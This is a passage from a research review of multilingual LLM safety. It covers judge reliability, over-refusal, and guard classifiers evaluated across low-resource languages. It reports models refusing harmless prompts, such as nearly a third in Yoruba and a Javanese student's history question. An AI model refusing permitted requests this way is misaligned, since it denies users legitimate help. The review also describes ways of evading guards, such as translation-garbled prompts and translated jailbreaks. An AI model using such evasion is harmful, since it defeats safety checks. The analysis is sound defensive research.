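Agreement also depended on which model wrote the answers. In Igbo, GPT-4.1's judgements matched the speakers' 72.3% of the time on answers from GPT-5.2, but only 44.9% of the time on answers from GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 refuses more often, and a clear refusal is probably easier to recognise than a confused or partly harmful answer. If so, judges are least reliable for the models whose safety is most in doubt.

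Other studies report much better agreement, usually as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Aziz and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 92.5% of 600 answers, a kappa of 0.787. Chance agreement was therefore about 65%, which is high because most answers had the same label. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found a kappa between 0.81 and 0.84 for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi when the judge only had to decide whether an answer was safe.

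Both of these judges had an easier task because they chose between two labels instead of three. A judge that confuses a deflection with a refusal makes a mistake in TukaBench, but not in a test that counts both as safe. The languages also differ. Model judges seem good enough to sort safe answers from unsafe ones in languages such as Hindi, but in Amharic or Igbo, researchers need native speakers to check a sample. Atil and colleagues had speakers check 100 answers in each language except Swahili, for which they had not found a speaker.

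### Refusing harmless requests

People who use low-resource languages may also get too many refusals. Lucas and colleagues use the term "dual curse" for a model that gives harmful answers more readily in these languages and is also less useful for ordinary purposes. They warn that a system trained on English examples may misclassify questions about religious practice in Muslim-majority countries as extremism and questions about colonial violence as hate speech.

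As their main evidence for the second half of the curse, they cite a fall of about 20 percentage points in how well GPT-4 followed instructions in low-resource languages. That shows the model was less useful, but not that it refused more. They also describe a model that refused to answer a Javanese-speaking student's question about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66 but answered the same question in English. They attribute this refusal to GPT-5 in one place and GPT-4 in another, and the study they cite is from 2024, before GPT-5 existed.

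Aziz and colleagues provide better evidence because they measured refusals of harmful and harmless prompts separately. Each cell gives the share of harmful prompts refused, then the share of harmless prompts refused.

| Model | Swahili | Amharic | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 86.2%, 1.0% | 72.7%, 14.4% | 66.6%, 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.6%, 0.8% | 9.8%, 7.0% | 20.8%, 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.9%, 9.0% | 4.4%, 5.4% | 43.5%, 39.8% |

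Over-refusal varied by model and language. The models refused an average of 9.8% of harmless prompts across the six low-resource languages, and in Swahili two of them refused almost none. But in Yoruba, Gemma refused nearly a third of harmless prompts, and Qwen refused harmless prompts almost as often as harmful ones. The true figures may be somewhat lower, since the judge was more likely to misclassify an answer as a refusal than the reverse. Some of the refusals may also have occurred because the model couldn't understand the question.

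Lucas and colleagues recommend that developers publish the attack success rate and false refusal rate for each language, using matched prompts and checks by fluent speakers. Qwen refused harmful prompts almost twice as often in Yoruba as in Swahili, so a test with only harmful prompts would make Yoruba look safer.

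## Training safety classifiers for many languages

When a model's own safety training is weak in a language, a guard may still catch harmful requests if it was trained to judge requests in that language. A developer can translate each prompt into English and use an English guard, train the guard on examples in every language it needs to cover, or train it on a few languages and rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which training in some languages improves performance in others.

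Most studies of multilingual guards report F1 in its usual form:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, and precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. If a test contains only harmful prompts, every flag is correct, so a guard that flags everything gets a perfect score of 100.

### Translating each prompt into English

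Suppose that translation keeps the harmful meaning of 80% of harmful prompts. The English guard catches 95% of these and 30% of the rest, perhaps because a suspicious word survives. Its overall recall is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 82%.

The guard now misses 18% of harmful prompts, compared with 5% in English. An attacker could get a higher share past it by running draft prompts through a public translation service and choosing the ones it garbles, as long as the protected model can still interpret the originals.

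Harmful text is also harder to translate than ordinary text. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Lost in Localization* that most standard translation models either tone down toxic content or mistranslate local idioms and slang. The guard may classify a toned-down translation as harmless.

Translation seems to work better in well-resourced languages. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) had people check 50 machine-translated items in each of 16 languages, most of them widely used. The raters scored the translations 81 out of 100 on average. Their majority verdict on whether an item was harmful was nearly always the same for the English original and the translation (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Individual raters agreed much less, with an alpha of 0.46, so disagreement about what counts as harmful was a bigger problem than translation.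 However, these translations were from English, and a guard of this kind needs translations into English.

Bansal and Mishra provide some indirect evidence of how well an English guard could do. They tested several guards on an English version of IndicSafe, a set of prompts for South Asian languages. WalledGuard, which supports only English, had an F1 of 88.1. CREST-Large, the larger version of their own multilingual guard, scored 84.9 on the English prompts and 81.8 on the prompts in South Asian languages. WalledGuard's score in English was 6.3 points higher than CREST-Large's in South Asian languages, and about half of that gap remained when both were tested in English.

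The English prompts are probably the originals. Bansal and Mishra describe them as translations, but *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a review of translations into the South Asian languages. If the English prompts are the originals, 88.1 is roughly what WalledGuard could achieve with perfect translation, and real translation errors would lower it.

Translation also adds a delay before the guard can check the prompt. Checking the model's answer is harder, because the system has to translate it as the model generates it, and the end of a sentence may change how the beginning should be translated.

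### Training on translated examples

A developer can instead translate the training data once, before deployment. In *SEALGuard*, Shan, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 29,604 English prompts and used Google Translate to translate them into nine languages used in Southeast Asia, including Lao, Khmer and Burmese. They trained the guard on the English and translated versions of only 5% of the prompts and tested it on 90%. They kept all versions of a prompt on the same side of the split so that the guard never trained on a translation of a test prompt.

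They started with SeaLLM, a general-purpose model for the region's languages, and adapted it using a method called LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights W unchanged and adds a correction made from two much smaller matrices, A and B:

W_new = W + AB.

With the settings that Shan and colleagues used, adapting a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix would require training about 57,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million. SeaLLM caught 15% of harmful prompts before the adaptation and 97% afterwards. A version with 1.5 billion parameters did almost as well as the full 7-billion-parameter guard, so the method doesn't need a large model.

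The table shows the share of harmful prompts that existing guards caught in the same test.

| Guard | Plain requests, English | Plain requests, other nine languages | Jailbreaks, all ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 58.8% | 49.6% | 41.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 59.7% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | about 45% | about 45% | about 45% |

The smallest guard appears to have no language gap, but this may be because it doesn't work in any of the languages. Its precision was only about 36%, and about 36% of the test prompts were harmful, so flagging prompts at random would have given the same precision.

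The comparison is also unfair to Llama Guard, which supports eight languages according to *PL-Guard* (2025). Only two of them, English and Thai, are in this test. The results are useful to a developer considering Llama Guard for Lao, but they don't show that SEALGuard's method is better than training Llama Guard on the same data.

SEALGuard's scores probably overstate how well it would work in normal use. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, while most of the harmful ones came from BeaverTails, a safety data set, so the guard could do well partly by learning to tell the two collections apart. Shan and colleagues also used the same nine types of jailbreak in training and testing, and every prompt in a jailbreak format was harmful. SEALGuard flagged only about 0.6% of the harmless prompts, but because none of them used a jailbreak format, we can't tell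 whether it has learned to flag the format itself.

PolyGuard covers 17 languages and has far more training data, with 1.47 million machine-translated examples and 0.43 million from real chatbot conversations. Kumar and colleagues also trained versions on each kind of data separately. The table gives results for the version based on Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training data | F1, PolyGuard's translated test set | F1, other multilingual tests | Recall, sets of harmful prompts |
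|---|---|---|---|
| Translated only | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.8 |
| Real conversations only | 64.7 | 74.6 | 82.3 |
| Both | 83.8 | 74.9 | 81.3 |

The guard trained only on real conversations did as well as the others on outside tests, although it had less than a third as many training examples as the guard trained on translations. It did badly only on PolyGuard's own test set, whose prompts come from the same English collection as the translated training data. This shared source may therefore explain much of a high score on a translated test set. Removing poor translations from the training data did not consistently improve results, possibly because some of the outside tests also contain poor translations.

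PolyGuard still did worse outside English. On MultiJail, which includes Swahili and other languages missing from PolyGuard's training data, its F1 was 93.9 in English and 86.4 outside English. On XSafety, its F1 fell from 72.1 to 35.3. Most of the other guards had a similar or larger drop on XSafety, so the test may be part of the problem.

### Languages claimed and languages tested

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). This figure comes from the Qwen3 models it is built on. Thirteen languages make up about 94% of its safety training data, and Chinese and English alone make up nearly half.

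The report's broadest test, on a set of toxic prompts called RTP-LX, covers 40 languages. The report gives separate scores for ten of them and a single average for the other 30. The largest guard, with 8 billion parameters, had an F1 of 92.1 in English and averaged 83.9 across the 30 languages. An average that high could still include a few languages in which the guard barely works. The report gives no results for most of the 119 languages.

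Qwen3Guard labels prompts as safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode treats controversial prompts as unsafe, and loose mode treats them as safe. The headline averages in the Qwen3Guard report use whichever mode did better on each test, but a developer has to choose a mode without knowing the right answers. On seven sets of English prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model averages 90.0 using the better mode for each set, but about 86 using either mode throughout. PolyGuard averages 87.0 on the same sets, so Qwen3Guard's apparent lead in English depends on switching modes. Qwen3Guard in strict mode does beat PolyGuard on the multilingual RTP-LX test, 85.0 to 80.9.

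### Training on 13 languages to cover 100

Bansal and Mishra built CREST to avoid training in every language. It uses XLM-R, an older and fairly small model that learned from unlabelled text in 100 languages. Their method has five steps:

1. Translate the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages and run them through XLM-R. Average the numbers it produces for each token to get one list per prompt, then average these lists to get one for each language.
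2. Sort the languages into eight clusters according to how similar their averages are.
3. Choose well-resourced languages from each cluster, 13 in total.
4. Translate the 30,000 training examples in Aegis 2.0, an English safety data set, into the chosen languages.
5. Train XLM-R on all of these examples to label prompts as safe or unsafe.

A guard trained on Hindi, for example, is meant to work in Marathi too, because XLM-R represents the two languages similarly. The table shows the training languages in each cluster and CREST-Large's average F1 in the 11 low-resource test languages, none of which were in its safety training.

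| Training languages | Unseen test languages, with F1 |
|---|---|
| Spanish | Galician 86.1 |
| English, German | Afrikaans 84.0, Icelandic 82.6 |
| Russian, Czech, Finnish | Slovenian 86.3 |
| Hindi, Tamil | Marathi 85.6, Sinhala 84.1 |
| Chinese, Vietnamese | Thai 84.7 |
| Arabic | Georgian 85.0, Pashto 83.7 |
| Swahili | Hausa 83.9 |
| Filipino | Javanese 86.3 |

The differences between language groups are small, especially for the larger version of the guard.

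| Language group | CREST-Base | CREST-Large |
|---|---|---|
| English | 83.7 | 86.3 |
| German and Spanish (in training) | 83.8 | 85.6 |
| French, Italian and Portuguese (unseen) | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| 11 low-resource languages (unseen) | 81.5 | 84.8 |

A serious problem with these averages is that a guard could score well by flagging every prompt. It would score 100 on four of the six test sets, which contain only harmful prompts, and 66.7 on a fifth, JBB-Behaviors, which has 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. If just over a quarter of the prompts in the sixth set were harmful, its average over all six would beat CREST-Large's 84.8.

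JBB-Behaviors is more informative because it includes harmless requests. On it, CREST-Large scored 78.1 in English and an average of 73.7 in the 11 low-resource languages, a gap of 4.4 points compared with 1.6 points in the overall averages. It scored 68.6 in Thai. CREST-Base scored 66.4 in Hausa and 62.4 in Thai, no better than it would have scored by flagging every request.

#### Transfer within and between clusters

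Bansal and Mishra trained separate guards on Hindi, Kannada and Sindhi and tested each on 15 languages in the Indic cluster. The Hindi guard averaged 85.6, the Kannada guard 84.8 and the Sindhi guard 78.0. On Sindhi itself, the Hindi guard scored 86.1 and the Sindhi guard 85.6. On Assamese, a guard trained on Assamese did slightly better than the Hindi guard, scoring 84.7 compared with 83.9. Machine-translated data in a low-resource language may therefore add little if the guard has already been trained on a well-resourced language in the same cluster, though data written by native speakers might add more.

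They also compared transfer between two clusters, using six test languages from each.

| Training data | Indic languages | East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Chinese | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Hindi and Chinese | 87.6 | 87.4 |

Each guard did better than the other in its own cluster, but the guard trained on Hindi did nearly as well as the one trained on Chinese in the East and Southeast Asian languages. Training on both gave the highest averages, but the improvement came entirely from the sets that contain only harmful prompts. On the two sets that also contain harmless prompts, the combined guard did slightly worse than the guard trained on the cluster's own language. It may simply have flagged more prompts of every kind.

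The experiments do not show that the clusters are necessary, because Bansal and Mishra did not compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen at random. Their reason for using eight clusters is also unclear. They chose the number with the highest inertia, which measures how far the languages lie from the centres of their clusters. Inertia normally falls as the number of clusters rises, so choosing the highest inertia would lead to a single cluster.

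CREST has a limit of 512 tokens, and Bansal and Mishra removed longer prompts from both training and testing. The results therefore don't cover longer jailbreaks, such as those that fill a prompt with examples or wrap a request in a long story.

Both authors work for Repello AI, which sells guardrails. Their results may still be correct, and they acknowledge that machine translation limits what the tests can show. They have released CREST-Base and the translated data, so other researchers can count the false alarms. They have not released CREST-Large, which has better results.

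### Setting a threshold for each language

A safety classifier may separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in a language and still perform badly because its threshold was chosen for English. Suppose harmless English prompts score 0 on average and harmful ones 4, with each group's scores normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless prompts and misses about 5% of the harmful ones. In another language, the averages are −0.5 and 2.5, with the same spread, so the same threshold misses about 43% of harmful prompts. Lowering it to 1.83 for that language would reduce this to about 25% while flagging 1% of harmless prompts, the same rate as in English.

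| | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| English, threshold 2.33 | 1% | 95% |
| Other language, threshold 2.33 | 0.2% | 57% |
| Other language, threshold 1.83 | 1% | 75% |

Users of the second language would see very few false refusals, so the guard's failure to catch 43% of harmful prompts might go unnoticed. Lowering the threshold recovers nearly half of the lost detections without exceeding the 1% limit on false alarms. Recovering the rest would require a guard that better separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

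The English threshold can also flag too many harmless prompts in other languages. If harmless prompts in a third language had an average score of 1, the threshold would flag about 9% of them.

Qwen3Guard's two modes work like two thresholds, and the effect of switching between them varies greatly by language. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter version's F1 scores on RTP-LX.

| Language | Strict mode | Loose mode |
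|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Spanish | 88.9 | 77.4 |
| Chinese | 90.6 | 62.4 |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 53.9 |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| Average of 30 others | 83.9 | 43.9 |

Changing from strict to loose mode can only remove flags, so the lower scores must come from missed harmful prompts. A developer who tested both modes only in English might accept a 17-point fall to reduce false alarms, without realising that the fall in Arabic was 45 points.

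Loose mode can also score higher than strict mode. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which introduces a competing guard, reports a multilingual test in which the same version of Qwen3Guard averaged 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode. The best setting therefore depends on both the language and what the test counts as harmful.

Setting a threshold for each language requires harmless prompts from people who speak it. With 1,000 such prompts and a target false positive rate of 1%, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, so even 1,000 prompts give only a rough estimate. The system also has to identify the language of each prompt, and many prompts mix several. On a set of harmful prompts that switch between languages, PolyGuard's F1 was about 89, compared with 94 on the English versions.

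### Testing on local prompts

Machine-translated tests can make a guard look better or worse than it is. Bansal and Mishra used the same translation systems for training and testing, and Shan and colleagues used Google Translate for both, so their guards could have learned patterns specific to those systems and scored higher as a result. Kumar and colleagues reduced this risk by using GPT-4o to translate the test set and other models to translate the training data. But if a translation loses the harmful meaning and keeps its "unsafe" label, a guard that correctly lets it through is marked wrong.

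Bansal and Mishra offer two tests as evidence that CREST copes with local culture. The first, IndicSafe, uses prompts that were at least partly translated, although they call it a native data set. Reviewers checked 720 of the translations and replaced 28. The second, Cultural Kaleidoscope, contains naturally collected questions about local cultures. Because all of these questions are labelled harmful, CREST-Large's F1 of 56.8 means it caught only about 40% of them. The smaller CREST-Base caught about 53%. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this result shows the limits of training on translated data.

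RabakBench, the data set that Chua and colleagues built for Singapore, starts with text that people there wrote. Its 1,341 examples in Singlish, an English-based creole, include comments from local web forums, similar comments rewritten as requests, and prompts that language models generated to fool existing guards. Chua and colleagues tested 13 guards and report that performance varied considerably between languages. But they had used some well-known guards, including Llama Guard 3, to find the difficult prompts, which puts those guards at a disadvantage. The Chinese, Malay and Tamil versions are translations from Singlish, so only the Singlish part tests a guard on local writing.

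*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Twi and Wolof. For each of about 500 local scenarios per language, the model Grok 3 wrote two safe and two unsafe prompts in English. Google's software translated them, and native speakers corrected the translations. The prompts were therefore not originally written in the languages tested, but including both safe and unsafe prompts for each scenario makes the test demanding, because a guard can't succeed by flagging every mention of a sensitive local topic.

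Nearly half of the guards had an F1 of 53.1 or less, averaged over the safe and unsafe labels, when random guessing would score about 50. General-purpose language models did better than the specialised guards. The guards that were best at recognising unsafe intent often had the largest gaps between English and the African languages, probably because a guard that does badly in English has less room to do worse in other languages.

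A guard's results in English can therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work in other languages. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), another benchmark for African languages, every model family scored highest in English, where one model reached an F1 of 98.6.

Local prompts may not always be harder than translated ones. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) treats the rates of unsafe answers it measured with machine-translated prompts as lower bounds, partly because of the drops in F1 reported in *UbuntuGuard*. But *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared translated and culturally localised prompts on four chat models in eight languages, and found that localisation made attacks on Apertus-8B more successful in every language but attacks on the other three models less successful in most languages. These tests measured the models' own refusals, so guards may respond differently.

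Training on local examples seems to help. Azime and colleagues used their data to train guards that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. They kept the test scenarios separate from the training ones, but Grok 3 wrote the prompts for both, so the guards still need to be tested on requests written by speakers of these languages.

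## Whether a fix learned in one language works in others

After a developer updates its guard against an attack observed in English, an attacker can translate the attack into another language. The developer may have no examples of that strategy in the new language. For instance, 20 strategies in 100 languages make 2,000 combinations. A developer that had observed all 20 strategies in English and five of them in each of ten other languages would have examples of 70 combinations, or 3.5%.

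Waiting for every combination of attack strategy and language to appear would take a long time. If a strategy makes up 1% of attacks and a language 0.1%, and the two are independent, the combination makes up one attack in 100,000. But an attacker can produce it deliberately with a translation service.

A guard may not need an example of every attack in every language. Multilingual models often represent a sentence and its translation in similar ways, so a guard that uses these representations might detect a translated attack even if it was trained only on the English version.

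### Matching prompts to known English attacks

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested a simple version of this idea. Their codebook is a fixed collection of 13,811 English attack prompts. A multilingual model turns each one into an embedding, and does the same for every new prompt x. The prompt's score is its similarity to the closest attack in the codebook:

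s(x) = max f(x)·c, over all c in C,

where f(x) is the prompt's embedding and C is the set of codebook embeddings. The guard blocks the prompt if the score reaches a threshold. It needs no further training and doesn't translate anything.

The researchers translated four English test sets into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, none of which is a low-resource language. The table gives results for their main embedding model. The ranges cover the three languages and two translation systems.

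| Test set | AUROC, English | AUROC, translated | Caught at 1% false positives, English | Caught at 1% false positives, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections from the codebook's source | 0.829 | 0.765–0.806 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Prompt injections from another source | 0.993 | 0.847–0.884 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.618 | 0.660–0.703 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.615 | 0.593–0.627 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

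The kind of prompt affected detection much more than the language did. On the second set, translation lowered the detection rate by 4 to 13 points. On Aegis 2.0, the guard missed nearly everything, in English as well as in translation.

Alanova and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the last two sets, since the first two contain many attacks built from similar templates. JailbreakBench also consists largely of plain harmful requests, which a codebook of disguised attacks is unlikely to match. Yet the guard caught only about a quarter of the English attacks in the first set, even though that set has little variety and came from the same source as the codebook.

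When the researchers put the filter in front of three chat models, successful attacks on the first set fell by an average of 96.2%. This seems inconsistent with a detection rate of 20–26%. In another experiment on the same set, the full codebook caught 98% of English attacks but also flagged 80% of harmless prompts, so a loose threshold may explain the large reduction. On Aegis 2.0, successful attacks fell by only 18.6%.

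Adding each new attack to the codebook will also tend to increase false alarms, unless the developer raises the threshold. The score is a maximum, so a new entry can raise a prompt's score but never lower it. With a quarter of the codebook, the guard caught 65% of attacks in one Russian translation and flagged 23% of harmless prompts. With the whole codebook, it caught 82% of the attacks and flagged 44% of the harmless prompts.

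### Finding the layers where translations align

Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, read the activations of the protected model itself. They looked for the layer where translations are most alike, using a measure called the U-Score:

U = average cos(eᵢ, lᵢ) − average cos(eᵢ, lⱼ), with i ≠ j.

Here eᵢ is the model's representation of an English sentence, lᵢ is its representation of the translation, and lⱼ is its representation of a different sentence in the other language. Cosine similarity (cos) is high when two vectors (lists of numbers) point in similar directions. If translations have an average similarity of 0.8 and unrelated sentences 0.3, the U-Score is 0.5. A layer with averages of 0.95 and 0.90 scores only 0.05, because it gives all sentences similar representations.

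In Llama-3.3-70B, the U-Score for natural languages was highest at layer 57 of 81. The score was much lower for ciphers such as Base64, which Verma and colleagues treat as artificial languages. They trained a small classifier, OmniGuard, on the activations from layer 57. On four tests of toxic text, its accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 59.1% for a classifier that used activations from the last layer.

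The training data came from 2,800 English examples, translated into 28 other languages and eight ciphers. The researchers kept 12 ciphers and 24 languages, including Amharic, Lao and Zulu, out of training. The table shows accuracy across all the languages and ciphers, whether or not they were used in training.

| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
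| OmniGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| AegisGuard, strict version | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2% | 75.8% | 24.7% |

PolyGuard, a guard for 17 languages by Kumar and colleagues, did better than OmniGuard in high-resource languages, but OmniGuard's accuracy fell much less in low-resource ones. OmniGuard averaged 81.9% in the languages and ciphers missing from its training, compared with 75.1% for a version of PolyGuard fine-tuned on the same languages as OmniGuard.

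These averages have the same weakness as CREST's. Most of the test sets contain only harmful prompts, so flagging everything would give a perfect score on them. AegisGuard's high score on ciphers may mean only that it flags text it can't read. Two of the seven translated test sets also contain harmless text. On these, in the unseen languages and ciphers, the fine-tuned PolyGuard scored 74.1% and 72.3%, slightly above OmniGuard's 72.8% and 71.4%. OmniGuard's lead therefore came entirely from the sets that contain only harmful prompts.

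OmniGuard adds almost no delay because, like Anthropic's probe, it reads the protected model's own activations, though this requires access to the model's internals. It can also use whatever information the model has extracted from the prompt, which brings it closer to the safety-capability parity that Wei and colleagues called for. It tended to be more accurate in languages where the model was better at judging sentiment.

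OmniGuard was less accurate on a new attack strategy than on new languages. When the researchers trained it only on English and tested it on requests hidden in Python code, its accuracy was close to 50%, which is chance on this balanced test. With fewer than five examples of such requests, its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. But the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so it may have learned to tell the collections apart rather than to recognise harm. The researchers didn't test the updated classifier on code attacks in other languages, so the results don't show whether the fix works there.

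### Training on translated attacks

In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that a detector trained only on English can miss most jailbreaks in other languages. They trained MLJailDe on 270 English jailbreaks and 270 harmless English prompts, then tested it on 30 other jailbreaks, each in English and ten other languages. It caught 35 of these 330 prompts (10.6%). Even if it missed five of the 30 English prompts, it caught only ten of the 300 translations.

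MLJailDe's training method seems to have made transfer worse when all the examples were in English, since the model it is built on, DeBERTa, caught 47.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on English examples. Poor transfer is to be expected in either case, because DeBERTa is a small language model trained mainly on English.

The full method adds translations of the training prompts in Bengali, Tamil, Urdu, Malayalam, Marathi, Telugu, Gujarati, Burmese, Javanese and Swahili. It creates them in three steps:

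1. A language model writes three translations of each prompt and translates them back into English.
2. The system discards translations that have changed the meaning.
3. It discards translated jailbreaks that no longer obtain a harmful answer, and harmless prompts that no longer obtain a similar answer to the original.

This left 1,239 jailbreaks and 2,232 harmless prompts, including the English originals. Only about 36% of the possible jailbreak translations remained, compared with 73% of the harmless ones. A developer who automatically translates an observed attack may therefore produce many examples that wouldn't work as attacks.

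MLJailDe then learns to give jailbreaks similar representations in every language and to keep them away from harmless prompts. For each prompt i, part of the training minimises

Lᵢ = −average over p of log[exp(sᵢₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)],

where p runs over the prompts in the batch with the same label, j runs over all the other prompts in the batch, and s is the cosine similarity of two representations. The value of τ is 0.1, so a similarity of 0.9 counts about 55 times as much as one of 0.5 (e⁴ ≈ 55). The loss falls when prompts with the same label move together and the others move away.

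This pulls all jailbreaks together, whatever their strategy. Jiang and colleagues also tried pulling together only translations of the same prompt. That version caught every jailbreak but wrongly flagged many more harmless prompts, so they didn't adopt it.

When trained on the translated data, MLJailDe had an average F1 of 97.3 over five runs, and its best run reached 98.5. Most of the improvement over English-only training came from the translations. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data scored 96.8, and MLJailDe scored 96.7 with unfiltered translations. Even plain machine translation of the training examples may be worth the effort for a developer who has observed an attack in English.

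#### What was unseen

The reported F1 of 97.1 on unseen languages is an average over ten tests. In each test, the researchers removed one of the ten low-resource languages from training and kept English and the other nine. F1 was 100 in Urdu and Javanese but 87.7 in Burmese, where the detector missed five of 30 jailbreaks. F1 stayed above 97 when they removed three languages at once and above 95 when they removed six.

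The attack strategies in the test set had probably also appeared in training. The researchers drew 300 jailbreaks at random from JailbreaksOverTime, a collection of prompts from different periods, and split them at random into training and test sets. A strategy in the Burmese test could therefore have appeared in training in ten other languages. Training on older attacks and testing on newer ones would have been harder and closer to what a developer faces.

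There are only 30 jailbreaks per language, so each missed attack lowers recall by 3.3 points. The detector processes at most 512 tokens, while prompts in the speed test averaged 1,526, so it probably classified many of them by their opening.

### Training the protected model

*MULBERE* (Dunca, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) changes the protected model instead of adding a guard. Its method, targeted latent adversarial training, searches for small changes to the model's activations that would make it give a harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse despite them. This could prepare the model for disguised requests that nobody has written yet, since the changes don't have to correspond to any real prompt.

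The researchers applied the method to Llama-2-7b-chat in English, Spanish, Korean, Arabic, Swahili and Amharic, one language after another. After each language, they trained the model on ordinary conversations to preserve its general abilities. They withheld Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded when the ordinary conversations were in English.

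| Language | Original model | Trained in English only | Trained in six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.7% | 7.0% | 2.6% |
| Spanish | 4.5% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| Korean | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Arabic | 4.5% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Swahili | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Amharic | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Mandarin (withheld) | 5.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Greek (withheld) | 5.9% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| Vietnamese (withheld) | 5.8% | 3.3% | 0.4% |

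Training in six languages reduced the average rate by 75%, from 4.1% to 1.0%, and also helped in the three languages left out of that training. The reduction was only about 53% when the researchers used translated conversations for the ordinary training. They attribute the smaller reduction to poor translations, some of which were nonsense.

Training only in English made the model slightly less safe in Mandarin and Spanish. Dunca and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to recognise a narrow set of English attacks. But it became less safe in English too, so a failure to carry over between languages can't be the whole explanation.

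The test used direct requests without jailbreaks, and the original model already refused most of them. Each sample had 100 requests, so harmful answers in Vietnamese fell from about six to fewer than one. The judge was also unreliable. On answers to harmless requests, its accuracy was 76% in English, 28% in Greek and 0% in both Swahili and Amharic, so the results show almost nothing about those last two languages. The researchers found little change in the model's general knowledge, but they didn't measure how often it refused harmless requests.

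### A safety prompt and a response classifier

Atil and colleagues tested two defences in ten languages on the models and jailbreaks described earlier. The first, self-verification, is an instruction that encourages the model to be safer. They adapted it from Self-Guard, in which a model learns to label its own answers as harmful or harmless. The table shows the share of unsafe answers to HarmBench requests under the prompt-based attack, before and after the instruction was added. The second figure in each cell is calculated from the percentage reductions they report.

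| Model | English | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.0% → 0.5% | 82.0% → 25.0% | 37.5% → 3.5% | 38.5% → 3.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 13.0% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 0.0% | 16.0% → 0.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 47.5% → 84.5% | 87.5% → 84.0% | 85.5% → 87.0% | 81.5% → 82.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.5% → 90.0% | 72.5% → 58.0% | 81.0% → 46.5% | 60.0% → 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% → 94.0% | 88.0% → 65.5% | 83.0% → 69.5% | 71.0% → 56.0% |
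| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% → 97.5% | 85.5% → 79.0% | 72.5% → 54.5% | 58.0% → 34.0% |

The instruction worked well on the two closed models in most languages, including Swahili and Telugu. On the open models it usually helped only a little, and it made Llama-3.1-70B much less safe in English. It also raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate of unsafe answers to plain English requests from 11.5% to 27.5%. A developer would have to test such an instruction on each model and in each language.

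The second defence is a small classifier applied to the model's answer. The researchers trained it on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to plain HarmBench requests, with no jailbreaks, then tested it on all six models' answers to jailbreaks. With the best configuration for each attack, its F1 was 87 on the logical formulas and 89 on the prompt-based attack. This supports the argument that unsafe answers can look much the same whatever strategy produced them.

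These scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that flagged every answer would have had an F1 of at least 78. About 64% of the answers to the prompt-based attack were unsafe, and the researchers also counted invalid answers as unsafe for this test. On other models' answers to plain requests, where unsafe answers are rarer, the best F1 was 68, and nearly half of that classifier's flags were wrong (a precision of 55%).

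### When both the strategy and the language are new

None of these experiments clearly withheld both an attack strategy and a language.

| Experiment | Attack strategy | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic codebooks | Not controlled | New: Russian, Chinese and Arabic |
| OmniGuard, translated requests | Mostly plain requests | New: 24 languages and 12 ciphers |
| OmniGuard, code attacks | New | English |
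| MLJailDe | Probably familiar | New: one, three or six at a time |
| MULBERE | Plain requests | New: Mandarin, Greek and Vietnamese |
| Atil and colleagues' response classifier | New | Apparently all in training |

The semantic codebook study came closest to testing new strategies across languages, because three of its test sets came from collections other than the codebook's source. But the researchers didn't check whether the codebook already contained the strategies in those sets. Two other studies tested new strategies only in English. Hawkins and colleagues left out one attack type at a time, and Choi and colleagues tested Membrane on English benchmarks.

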